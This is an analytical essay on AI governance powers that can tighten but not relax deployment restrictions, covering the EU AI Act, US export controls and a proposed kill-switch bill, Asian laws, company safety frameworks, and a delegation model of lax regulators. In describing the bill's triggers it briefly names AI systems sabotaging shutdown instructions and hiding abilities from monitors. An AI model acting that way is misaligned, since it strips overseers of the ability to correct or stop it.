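# Power to Tighten but Not to Relax Restrictions on AI Deployment

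## What it means to be able to restrict but not to relax

In October 2025, OpenAI reached an agreement with the state of California over its corporate restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can demand extra safety measures for an AI model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The memorandum does not mention a corresponding power to approve the release of a model that the company's managers have decided to withhold.

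The committee's power is an example of one-directional authority, which is the legal power to impose restrictions or make rules stricter but not to loosen them. Such authority appears in AI legislation, AI companies' internal rules, proposed treaties and bank regulation. Arguments about whether it is wise easily go wrong because the same description fits arrangements that work quite differently.

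Usually two bodies are involved. The frontline authority, such as a national regulator or a developer's management, sets the restriction. The overseer can step in when it finds the frontline authority too lax. At OpenAI, the frontline authority is management. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which covers dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

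Management can both tighten and relax restrictions. In September 2026 it delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model after OpenAI researchers raised security concerns (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, 2026). It has also kept an option to loosen its requirements. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI may adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise. The committee can add to management's requirements, but nothing in the memorandum lets it relax them. The finer limits of its power are not public. OpenAI has not disclosed the contract that is supposed to give the committee a right of approval, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over the restructuring, has pointed out.

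### Four forms

A top-up power lets an overseer add to a requirement that a frontline authority has set, but not reduce it. OpenAI's committee would use this power if it required another round of security testing for a model that already met the company's thresholds. The standard example outside AI is the European Central Bank (ECB), which can set higher capital buffers (capital that banks must hold above their minimum requirement to absorb losses) than national authorities have chosen, but not lower ones. *Macroprudential policy and powers within the Eurosystem* (ECB, 2019) explains this limit by the ECB's role as a backstop.

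A power to hold back a release applies before the public has the system, and its holder can use it by withholding approval, without writing a rule. Delaware's attorney general, who also reviewed the restructuring, obtained the same commitment on halting releases, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, described the power more mildly in Fortune (2025), saying that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". At a trial in May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He added that on many other occasions it had asked for more information before its final review, and that these requests had also delayed the model. A body with this power can therefore slow a release without issuing an order. It cannot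 compel a release, and it has no say over a model that the developer prefers to keep to itself.

A non-regression clause is a legal provision that forbids changes that lower the existing level of protection. It takes power away from whoever could otherwise loosen the rules, including the frontline authority, and gives no new power to an overseer. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, places special duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, and its Article 7, due to apply from December 2027, governs changes to the list of those uses. Under Article 7(3), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the European Commission may remove a use from the list only if the use no longer poses any significant risk and the removal does not decrease the overall level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. A 2026 amendment to the Act extends the idea to AI in products that already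 have their own EU safety law. That other law may displace some of the Act's requirements, but only where it protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall.

The word "overall" in both provisions leaves room to loosen one rule if other rules make up the difference, so a clause of this type is less rigid than a flat ban on loosening. OpenAI's promise that overall risk will not rise when it adjusts its requirements is a similar commitment by a private company.

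A stop order suspends, withdraws or limits an AI system that is already available, as the US government's June 2026 directive on two of Anthropic's models did. It becomes one-directional when nobody has set out how the system may return to use. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, finds this gap in the EU AI Act, which requires a business using a high-risk system to suspend it on certain signs of danger but does not set the conditions for resuming use. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance in the United States, Europe and Asia. Seven contain binding requirements to stop, and none fully specifies when operation may resume.

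In such a case the asymmetry arises because the rules lack a lifting procedure, not because they prohibit lifting the restriction. A lifting procedure specifies who may end a restriction, on what evidence, by when and in what stages. Without one, somebody may well have the power to end the order, but the developer cannot tell who that is or what would persuade them, and has no date to plan around.

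### Other bodies' rules and one's own

A body that "cannot relax" restrictions may be unable to loosen other bodies' rules but still able to withdraw its own, or it may be unable to withdraw even its own. The phrase tends to obscure this difference, which later arguments depend on.

Some invented numbers show how different. Suppose a national regulator requires 30 days of safety testing before a release, and an overseer with a top-up power raises this to 90. Developers must satisfy whichever requirement is stricter. If *f* is the frontline authority's figure and *o* is the overseer's, the requirement in force is

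R = max(*f*, *o*) = max(30, 90) = 90 days.

A year later, better testing tools arrive, and both bodies come to think that 30 days is enough. If the overseer may revise its own figure, it lowers *o* and R falls back to 30. It cannot bring R down to 20, because *f* is still 30 and only the regulator can change *f*. If the overseer may raise *o* but never lower it, R stays at 90. Under that rule, the requirement is always at least as strict as the strictest figure the overseer has ever set, whatever it has learned since.

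An overseer that can withdraw its own restriction can treat it as provisional, acting on thin evidence and correcting itself when better evidence comes in. An overseer that can't withdraw a restriction has to consider, before imposing it, whether it could accept the restriction lasting indefinitely, or until some other body chose to end it. This might make it more cautious about restricting, so an argument for or against one of these overseers doesn't automatically apply to the other.

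Both positions appear in the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025). The treaty proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the computing power used to train AI models, a stage that comes before deployment. A technical body would police the caps. If monitoring turned up worrying capabilities, that body could pause a training run until it judged the run safe to continue, so it could end its own pause. A state that discovered a run above the caps would have to halt it and could not let it resume without the technical body's approval.

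A body can end up unable to lift its own restriction without anyone having planned it. The law may give the power to lift it to someone else, or may not mention lifting at all. A non-regression clause, which forbids lowering the existing level of protection, can have the same effect less obviously. Once an overseer adds a requirement, it arguably becomes part of that existing level, and the clause would then prevent the overseer from removing it.

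### Law, procedure and incentives

The asymmetry described so far is one of legal authority, meaning what a body may do at all. People often confuse it with two other imbalances.

A procedural asymmetry exists when a body can both tighten and relax restrictions, but one is slower or needs more consent. The European Commission can add uses to the EU AI Act's high-risk list and remove them through the same kind of legal act, but removal is harder. To add a use, the Commission must meet conditions about the use itself, namely the area it falls in and the risk it poses. To remove one, it must also satisfy the test about the overall level of protection under EU law.

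Procedure can also make an emergency restriction easier to impose than to keep. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the head of the technical body may change the caps on training immediately where inaction poses a security risk. The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the approval of an Executive Council. The council's founding members are the United States and China, and either can veto the change.

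The third imbalance is in incentives, because officials or managers expect more blame for one kind of error than for the other. If a regulator approves a system that then hurts people, the victims can be identified and there may be an inquiry. If it blocks a system that would have done some good, the people who would have benefited may never find out. The imbalance can also discourage restriction, since a regulator that suspends a popular service will quickly hear from the service's users and maker, while nobody will thank it for an accident that did not happen.

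A regulator's legal powers may not match how it behaves. A regulator may have full legal power to lift its restrictions, under a procedure no harder than the one for imposing them, yet never lift any because its staff fear being the ones who approved it. From outside, it looks just like a body that can only tighten restrictions, but an amendment granting it the power to relax them would change nothing, since it already has that power. Conversely, an overseer whose statute lets it only tighten may seldom do so if every attempt brings a fight with the industry. In both cases, the text of the law is a poor guide to how strict the rules will end up.

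### Two errors

Anyone who decides on a deployment can err by allowing a harmful one or by blocking a harmless one. Perez illustrates a similar pair of errors with the red stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But a sudden stop can injure riders, so pressing the button without good reason is also dangerous.

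An overseer with a top-up power can add restrictions but not remove them, so it can correct a frontline authority that has allowed something harmful. If the frontline authority has blocked something harmless, the overseer can argue against the decision and publish its reasons, but it cannot lift the restriction.

Over-restriction means restricting AI deployment more strictly, or for longer, than the risk warrants. The definition includes duration because a restriction that was justified when imposed can become excessive without anyone making a new decision. For example, a regulator may be right to order a developer to withdraw a faulty model. If the order is still in force three months later, after the developer has fixed the fault, it has become over-restriction.

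Inaction bias is a regulator's tendency not to act when the drawbacks of acting are immediate and visible but the benefits are delayed and uncertain. Before a regulator has restricted anything, this bias favours the deployment, because a stop order would take a service away from users this week to prevent a harm that might never occur. Once the order is in force, doing nothing leaves the restriction in place, so the same bias can prolong it if lifting it would bring immediate criticism and only doubtful gains.

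## Who may tighten and who may relax AI rules today

Under the EU AI Act, many parties can or must stop an AI system. A business using a high-risk system may have to suspend it, the supplier must correct, disable or withdraw it if it breaks the rules, and national regulators can ban it. Far fewer parties can loosen the Act's rules, and doing so takes much longer.

### Changing the rules in the EU

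The European Commission can change some parts of the Act by a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers the Act gives it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can object to the measure, but it does not need their approval.

Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can add systems to the high-risk list, but it can remove them only if the overall level of protection does not fall. Under Articles 6(6) to 6(8), it can also change the conditions that decide whether a system counts as high-risk, subject to the same limit.

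General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have their own rules. Some carry extra duties because of the scale of the risks they pose, and Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the thresholds for this category. The Commission can use this power to relax the rules as well as tighten them, since raising a threshold releases the models below it from the extra duties. A company can also ask the Commission to reassess a model's classification under Article 52(5).

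None of these powers covers the dates on which duties begin. To postpone the duties on high-risk systems, the Commission had to propose a new law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and take it through the full legislative process. It published the proposal on 19 November 2025 (law firm Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*). The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and signature on 8 July. The law took effect on 27 July (Slovenian regulator AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

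The process took 250 days and ended six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun to apply. According to an unofficial guide to the amendment, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delay is 16 months for uses on the high-risk list and 12 months for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws.

The legislators gave practical reasons for this. The technical standards for companies and the national bodies that would check compliance were both late, which made the burden heavier than expected. Neither reason has to do with high-risk systems turning out safer than people had thought.

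Besides delaying duties, the amendment weakened some. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and now they have to take measures to help staff develop it. That duty was already in force, so the unofficial guide's claim that the amendment rolled back nothing in force seems wrong. The legislators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether AI inside a product is high-risk. An AI feature now qualifies only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, which excludes features meant purely for convenience or better performance. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that machinery moved to a part of the Act with fewer obligations.

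The same law also tightened the Act by banning AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Parliament and the Council can both tighten and relax the Act because its non-regression clauses bind the Commission when it uses its delegated powers, not the legislature. The legislators did state in the preamble that simplification should not reduce the protection the Act seeks to achieve.

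Future relaxations may be quicker for AI in products that have their own safety law, because the Commission can now limit the EU AI Act's requirements for such AI by delegated act. The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include most of what the supplier of a high-risk system has to do. The non-regression clause described earlier applies, so the Commission could not use the power simply to give companies more time.

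### Taking a system off the EU market

Powers over individual systems work much faster. Each member state has a market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks products on sale. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act must require the company responsible to bring it into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does not do enough by then, the authority must itself restrict or ban the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

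A national measure can then spread across the EU. Under Article 81(2), if the Commission finds the measure justified, every member state must restrict the system. If the Commission finds it unjustified, the country that imposed it must withdraw it. If Portugal bans a tool for screening job applicants and the Commission backs the ban, the other 26 countries must act against the tool too. If the developer repairs the tool the following year and satisfies the Portuguese regulator, no matching rule obliges the other 26 to let it back in. The Commission's review settles whether Portugal's ban was justified, not whether the repaired tool is safe.

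Article 83 covers formal faults that a company has failed to correct, such as missing technical documents or a missing CE mark (the label showing that a product meets EU rules). The authority must then restrict the system or have it taken off the market, but the company has a fairly obvious way out, which is to supply whatever was missing.

Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The authority must require the company to remove the risk, within a period the authority may set. This restriction is harder to end because showing compliance is not enough. The company has to persuade the regulator that the danger has passed, and the Act does not specify what evidence would be sufficient. The effect across the EU is weaker, though. As Perez points out, the Commission decides only whether the national measure was justified and may propose others, so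 the measure does not automatically bind every country.

For general-purpose models, the power belongs to the Commission. Article 93 allows it to request that a company restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission's AI Office to a dangerous model, but it cannot restrict one.

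The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop button" for the people whom the business using the system has assigned to oversee it. Public authorities cannot press it themselves, so a regulator has to order the company to recall the system. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system already in use.

### The United States

Congress has not passed a law that lets the federal government halt an AI model. The government's strongest tool so far has been export control, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The bureau can forbid a company to export listed goods, software or data without a licence. The legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written before these events, explains that even showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it. The bureau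 can also notify a single company that a particular action needs a licence. These rules generally do not cover software that anyone can freely obtain and pass on, so they offer little control over openly published models.

An authority that grants licences can relax restrictions as well as tighten them, because it can issue the licences it requires. But export law lacks a public procedure suited to AI models. The government has not published its June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models or stated the directive's legal basis. The directive barred foreign nationals from using two models, and because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models for everyone. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to do so. The government later allowed the models to return, but a company that receives a similar directive has no published rule on how to end it.

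Executive Order 14,409, which the president signed a week before the directive, did not provide a legal basis for it. The order directs officials to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which the government could examine advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing or clearance before release, so no one can impose a restriction under the framework and there is none to lift. The order assigns AI security tasks to five senior officials without naming a lead.

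The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre, also cannot restrict models. It tests them under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with its predecessor in August 2024, and Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026. Even so, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the government's request, under protest, and Perez attributes the government's leverage to these agreements. A developer cannot appeal such a request, because there is no order to appeal against.

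Testing bodies without powers are common elsewhere too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions that do not host a leading AI developer, counting the EU as one. Only 22% of the provisions it identified were in binding law, and almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings.

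American states have mostly required companies to report problems. For example, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make developers of advanced models report serious safety incidents, but don't let the officials who receive the reports suspend a model.

### How an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would end

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9917, would create the missing federal power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. By late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

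Lieu's draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut a system down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

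The Secretary could act only after an incident had happened, not on a forecast alone. The incident could be an AI system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities from a monitoring mechanism, or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. Unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of economic damage would also count. Incidents during structured testing would not count. Broadband Breakfast notes that this might exclude the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, because the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

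The bill is much more detailed on stopping a system than on restarting it. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, which would at least make restoration technically possible. It would have to warn users and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order, and the government would verify this. Congress would receive a report on why the Secretary acted and what the order required. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $20 million a day.

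A company can challenge an order in two ways. It has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the order.

Suppose the Secretary orders a shutdown on 1 March. The company must petition by 3 March, and if it has heard nothing by 8 March, its petition has failed. It can go to court until 30 April. If its engineers finish repairing the system in June, these deadlines will have passed, and the company will have nothing else it can file under the bill.

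The Secretary could presumably withdraw the order, since the official who issues an order can usually revoke it. But the order has no expiry date, and the bill neither requires the Secretary to review it nor sets a standard that a repaired system must meet. The bill also lacks a provision like the EU's, under which a company can ask for a reassessment once circumstances have changed. The bill doesn't forbid relaxation, but it leaves the timing and the test entirely to the Secretary, and after the first week the company could do little except sue or wait.

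### Korea, Vietnam and China

In South Korea, an older law on digital services lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across agencies and no dedicated body runs it. A separate AI law, which took effect in January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a violation, but only after an investigation.

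Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets the authorities require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment after a serious incident. The words "temporary" and "reassessment" suggest that lawmakers expected some systems to return to use, but the law does not specify how long a temporary suspension may last. Companies with systems that were already running have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that period, the authorities can have such a system suspended if they decide it risks causing serious harm.

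Chinese regulators normally try milder measures before ordering a company to stop a service. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, they can warn the company, criticise it publicly or set a deadline for corrections. They suspend the service if the company refuses to make them or the circumstances are serious. Rules on human-like chatbots, in force since July 2026, follow a similar sequence and also require the company itself to limit or stop its service when it discovers a major security threat.

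A company that has broken a Chinese rule or the Korean AI law knows what it did wrong and can guess that correcting it will help. The trigger for an emergency shutdown in Korea is imminent harm, which may be unrelated to any breach, so the company may have no violation to correct and less idea of what would help.

### Companies' own rules

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but management approves looser terms. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of dangerous capability, the company's Preparedness Framework also commits it to stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated testing environments,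 but development continued. One could defend this partial stop as sensible, but OpenAI was deciding how to apply its own rule.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out three scenarios for what competitors might be doing, and in two of them Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment as needed. How strict this commitment is therefore depends partly on other companies, as does OpenAI's option to adjust its requirements. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, updated in April 2026, provides for withholding a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but the company makes that judgement before deployment. Perez finds that none of the three frameworks covers stopping a model that is already running.

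All three frameworks are voluntary, and each company writes its own. A company can loosen its terms by issuing a new version, and the framework itself doesn't require a regulator's consent. A promise to a state attorney general, such as OpenAI's, is harder to drop because the company made it to someone else.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed with the president in September 2026, recommends internal controls, outside audits and a board committee at each company, but contains nothing about halting a system. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to hold back or withdraw a model if its risks to society at large are unacceptable, but they decide themselves whether the risks are that serious.

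### What a survey of forty instruments found

Perez's survey covers laws, executive measures, international agreements, technical standards and company frameworks that mainly govern AI. It leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that ban a particular output, such as deepfakes.

Perez checked each instrument for a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, and a requirement to build in the ability to stop. Perez also recorded what the halt would affect, such as a running system, a service, a product's presence on the market or a decision to develop a model. An order to end a violation counted if obeying it might mean shutting the service down. Suspending one misbehaving user did not count, because everyone else could keep using the system.

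The seven instruments with a binding requirement are the EU AI Act, the two Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law, the two sets of Chinese rules and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian law differs from the other six. It applies when a business alters a licensed system, such as an image or video generator, so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. The supplier must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, and the business must stop using the system, which keeps running for other users.

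Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide a way to stop a system in operation. None of the forty instruments specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

The figure of seven out of forty depends partly on how Perez counted. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, all addressing much the same problem, and nine more are technical standards or voluntary commitments by companies. Counting the chatbot laws as one would make the figure seven out of 28. Perez also says the list is probably incomplete, and worked from unofficial translations of the Chinese and Vietnamese texts.

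The finding about returning to service depends less on how the counting is done, since it holds for each of the seven laws that can force a halt. But it applies only to AI instruments. The survey does not cover general administrative law, which may let an agency revoke its own order or let a company challenge one in court. A developer whose system was halted would therefore probably have some way to return it to service, but would have to look outside the law that halted it.

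The table compares the main instruments. "No specific rule" means that the instrument itself does not set out how a restriction ends.

| Instrument | Who can tighten or restrict | Who can relax or lift | Procedure and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk classification (Articles 6 and 7) | Commission | Commission, if overall protection does not fall | Delegated act |
| EU duties and start dates | Parliament and Council | Parliament and Council | Full legislation; the Digital Omnibus took 250 days |
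| EU action against a system (Articles 79 to 83) | National regulators; other countries must follow if the Commission backs a measure under Article 81 | The country must withdraw a measure that the Commission finds unjustified; no specific rule for a repaired system | Under Article 79, the company has at most 15 working days to act |
| EU general-purpose models (Articles 51, 52 and 93) | Commission | Commission can raise thresholds or reassess a model; no specific rule for one it has had withdrawn | Delegated act for thresholds; company's request for reassessment |
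| US export controls | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Licence requirement or letter to a company; 90 minutes to comply in June 2026 |
| Executive Order 14,409 and CAISI | Nobody | Nothing binding to lift | Voluntary access and testing |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary or appeals court; no specific rule for a repaired system | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days, court filing within 60 days; no expiry date |
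| South Korea | Any central agency head in an emergency; science minister for violations | No specific rule | On request in an emergency; otherwise after an investigation |
| Vietnam | Competent state agencies | No specific rule | After a serious incident; suspension is "temporary" but has no set length |
| China | Sector regulators | No specific rule | Usually after a company refuses to make corrections |
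| OpenAI | Management; Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Management | Internal decision |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | The company | The company | New version of its framework |

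## The case for an overseer that can only tighten

Supporters of an overseer that can only tighten see it as a backstop that catches dangerous decisions the frontline authority lets through and otherwise leaves that authority alone. Brad Carson, a former congressman who campaigns for AI regulation, called state lawmakers a backstop in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), when a draft bill in Congress threatened to stop states from adding to federal AI rules. The argument depends on the frontline authority nearly always erring by being too lax, in which case an overseer needs the power to tighten and has little use for the power to loosen.

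### Why the frontline authority might be too lax

In *Preemption Hard Look Review, Regulatory Interaction, and the Quest for Stewardship* (2009), the American law professor William Buzbee gives a reason to expect lax regulation. Laws on health and the environment are meant to protect people over the long term, but the officials who apply them and the companies they regulate tend to seek immediate rewards. He points out that interest groups can offer the executive branch electoral or financial benefits straight away. The people a strict rule would protect may not know for years that they needed it.

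Lawmakers in Utah faced this kind of pressure in early 2026. Their bill, HB 286, would have required developers of the largest AI models to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill may have been a poor one, so its failure does not prove that Utah's rules are now too lax.

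Broader evidence comes from Perez, who had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez retained, nobody stopped the system. This fits the claim that laxity is the usual error but can't establish it, because a collection of harmful incidents leaves out every harmless system that somebody wrongly blocked. Also, in many of the incidents nobody had the legal authority or the technical means to stop the system, which is different from having the power and declining to use it.

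Supporters add that a lax decision may be permanent, because nobody can yet verify that every copy of a dangerous model has been deleted (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*).

### Lobbying and the first decision

A company has less to gain from lobbying an overseer that cannot loosen restrictions. If a regulator requires 30 days of safety testing and a company wants only 10, an overseer that can only tighten the requirement cannot help. If the overseer could also loosen it, the company would have a second body to lobby for the 10 days.

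The company may still lobby the overseer to do nothing. The White House, for example, opposed Utah's bill even though Utah had no power to loosen a federal rule. But when an overseer has only a top-up power, the most a company can win by lobbying it is the frontline authority's own rule.

Companies can also try to have the overseer's power removed. In the United States they do this by arguing that federal decisions override state law, and Buzbee regards such requests as inherently pleas for less regulation. He cites a congressional staff report describing how career officials at the Food and Drug Administration objected to the agency's claims that its decisions overrode state law, while political appointees backed the claims, as the industry wanted.

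The limit on the overseer also protects the frontline authority's role. If an overseer can revise decisions in either direction, it can substitute its own judgement every time, which reduces the frontline authority's decision to little more than advice. An overseer with only a top-up power has to leave alone every decision that is already strict enough. National bank regulators keep the first decision on capital buffers alongside the European Central Bank in this way. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate at which Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, made a related case for the states. He called them "laboratories of democracy" because they can try different rules and give Congress examples to build on.

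The usual reason for leaving the first decision to a body that one expects to be too lax is that it knows more about the case. A simple model shows how much laxity that knowledge can justify.

### A model of a lax but well-informed authority

Economists call this a delegation problem. A legislature lets a better-informed authority decide, but limits the options it may choose from.

The risk warrants some strictness *s* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The authority can observe *s*, but the legislature cannot. A rule of strictness *r* causes society a loss of (*r* − *s*)², so a rule that is too strict does as much harm as one that is too lax by the same amount, and doubling the error quadruples the loss. The authority prefers a rule that is laxer than *s* by a constant amount *b*, so it would choose *r* = *s* − *b*. When *s* is smaller than *b*, this is negative, which means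 the authority's preferred rule is laxer than any the risk could warrant.

If *b* = 0.2, an authority with full discretion is always too lax by 0.2, and the loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The legislature could instead impose one fixed rule for every case. The best such rule is 0.5, the middle of the scale, and its expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. The authority does better despite its bias because it knows the facts of each case.

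The legislature can improve on both by setting a floor *f* and leaving the authority free to choose anything above it. The floor changes the authority's decision whenever *s* is below *f* + *b*. In those cases the rule is *f*, and in all others the authority is still too lax by *b*. The expected loss is

L(*f*) = ∫₀^(*f*+*b*) (*f* − *s*)² d*s* + (1 − *f* − *b*)*b*² = (*f*³ + *b*³)/3 + (1 − *f* − *b*)*b*².

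The derivative is *f*² − *b*², which equals zero when *f* = *b*. The best floor is therefore 0.2, the size of the authority's bias, and the expected loss falls to *b*² − 4*b*³/3, or about 0.029.

This floor binds whenever *s* is below 0.4. If *s* is 0.3, the authority would have chosen 0.1 and now has to choose 0.2, which halves its error. If *s* is 0.05, the floor makes the rule too strict by 0.15, but the authority would have made it too lax by 0.2. No decision ends up further from *s* than before. A higher floor would correct more lax decisions, but would also cause larger errors in cases that warrant very little restriction. Once the bias reaches 0.5, the best floor is 0.5 and binds in every case, so the authority's knowledge no longer affects the decision.

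Bengt Holmström, who posed the delegation problem in its modern form, showed that a continuous range of permitted choices is best under these assumptions. Here only the bottom of the range matters, because the authority never wants to go above 0.8. Melumad and Shibano (1991) allowed the bias to vary with *s* and found that a range is still best unless the bias is very sensitive to *s*, in which case the authority should get just two options. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, derived more general conditions and showed that a range remains best when the authority's preferences are close enough to the legislature's. A floor therefore suits a regulator that is moderately and steadily lax, but is less suitable for one that is strict about minor dangers and very lax about major ones.

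### Adding an overseer

The legislature has to set its floor without knowing *s*. Suppose an overseer can observe *s* in each case and raise the rule, but not lower it. The authority chooses *s* − 0.2, the overseer raises this to *s*, and the loss is zero. A power to loosen would add nothing, because the authority never chooses a rule stricter than *s*.

But the authority may be too strict. A regulator that has just been through a scandal may block harmless systems for fear of another. Suppose a share *q* of its decisions are too strict by 0.2 and the rest are too lax by 0.2. The overseer corrects every lax decision but can't correct the strict ones, which leaves an expected loss of 0.04*q*, the most that a power to loosen could remove. If one decision in ten is too strict, the power to tighten reduces the expected loss by 0.036, and a power to loosen would reduce it by a further 0.004. If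 half are too strict, the two powers reduce it equally.

| Arrangement, with errors of 0.2 | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| One fixed rule at 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Full discretion for a lax authority | 0.040 |
| Discretion above a floor of 0.2 | 0.029 |
| Overseer that observes *s* and can only tighten | 0 |
| The same overseer, when one decision in ten is too strict | 0.004 |

The size of the errors matters as well as their frequency. If one decision in ten is still too strict, but by 0.4, those decisions contribute 0.016, four times as much as before. So supporters need to show both that regulators are usually too lax and that, when they are too strict, the error is fairly small. A complete ban on a useful system might not be a small error.

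The overseer in this model is also unrealistically well informed. If it could effortlessly observe *s* in every case, nobody would need the frontline authority. A real overseer examines only some decisions and misjudges some of those. This is a problem because the frontline authority may leave unpopular decisions to the overseer once there is one. For example, a regulator that expects complaints about suspending a popular chatbot can wait for the overseer to do it and take the blame.

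An overseer that catches every lax decision would make the authority's laxity harmless. Suppose instead that it examines half of all decisions, chosen at random, and corrects them perfectly. If the authority stays 0.2 too lax, the expected loss is 0.02. If the authority relaxes further because it is relying on the overseer, the loss rises. Once the authority is more than about 0.28 too lax, the loss exceeds the original 0.04, and society would be better off without the overseer. An overseer that examines only one decision in ten could easily do more harm than good, because the authority needs to slip only from 0.2 to about 0.21 to cancel the benefit.

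### Floors and ceilings in American law

The US Constitution allows federal law to override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. A federal floor overrides only laxer state rules, while a federal ceiling also overrides stricter ones.

A federal floor works like a top-up power in that the stricter requirement, federal or state, applies. Congress and the states can therefore each make up for the other's laxity.

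Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that floors, which guard against too little regulation, are fundamentally different from ceilings, which guard against too much. A floor leaves other bodies free to act when the federal rule turns out to be weak or out of date. These include courts, which may uncover new evidence when an injured person sues. A ceiling leaves one institution to decide for everybody, so he prefers to call it a "unitary federal choice". In his words, "Vesting all decisionmaking power in one institution can freeze regulatory developments." Regulators and legislatures are slow, work from old information and can come under the influence of the industries they regulate.

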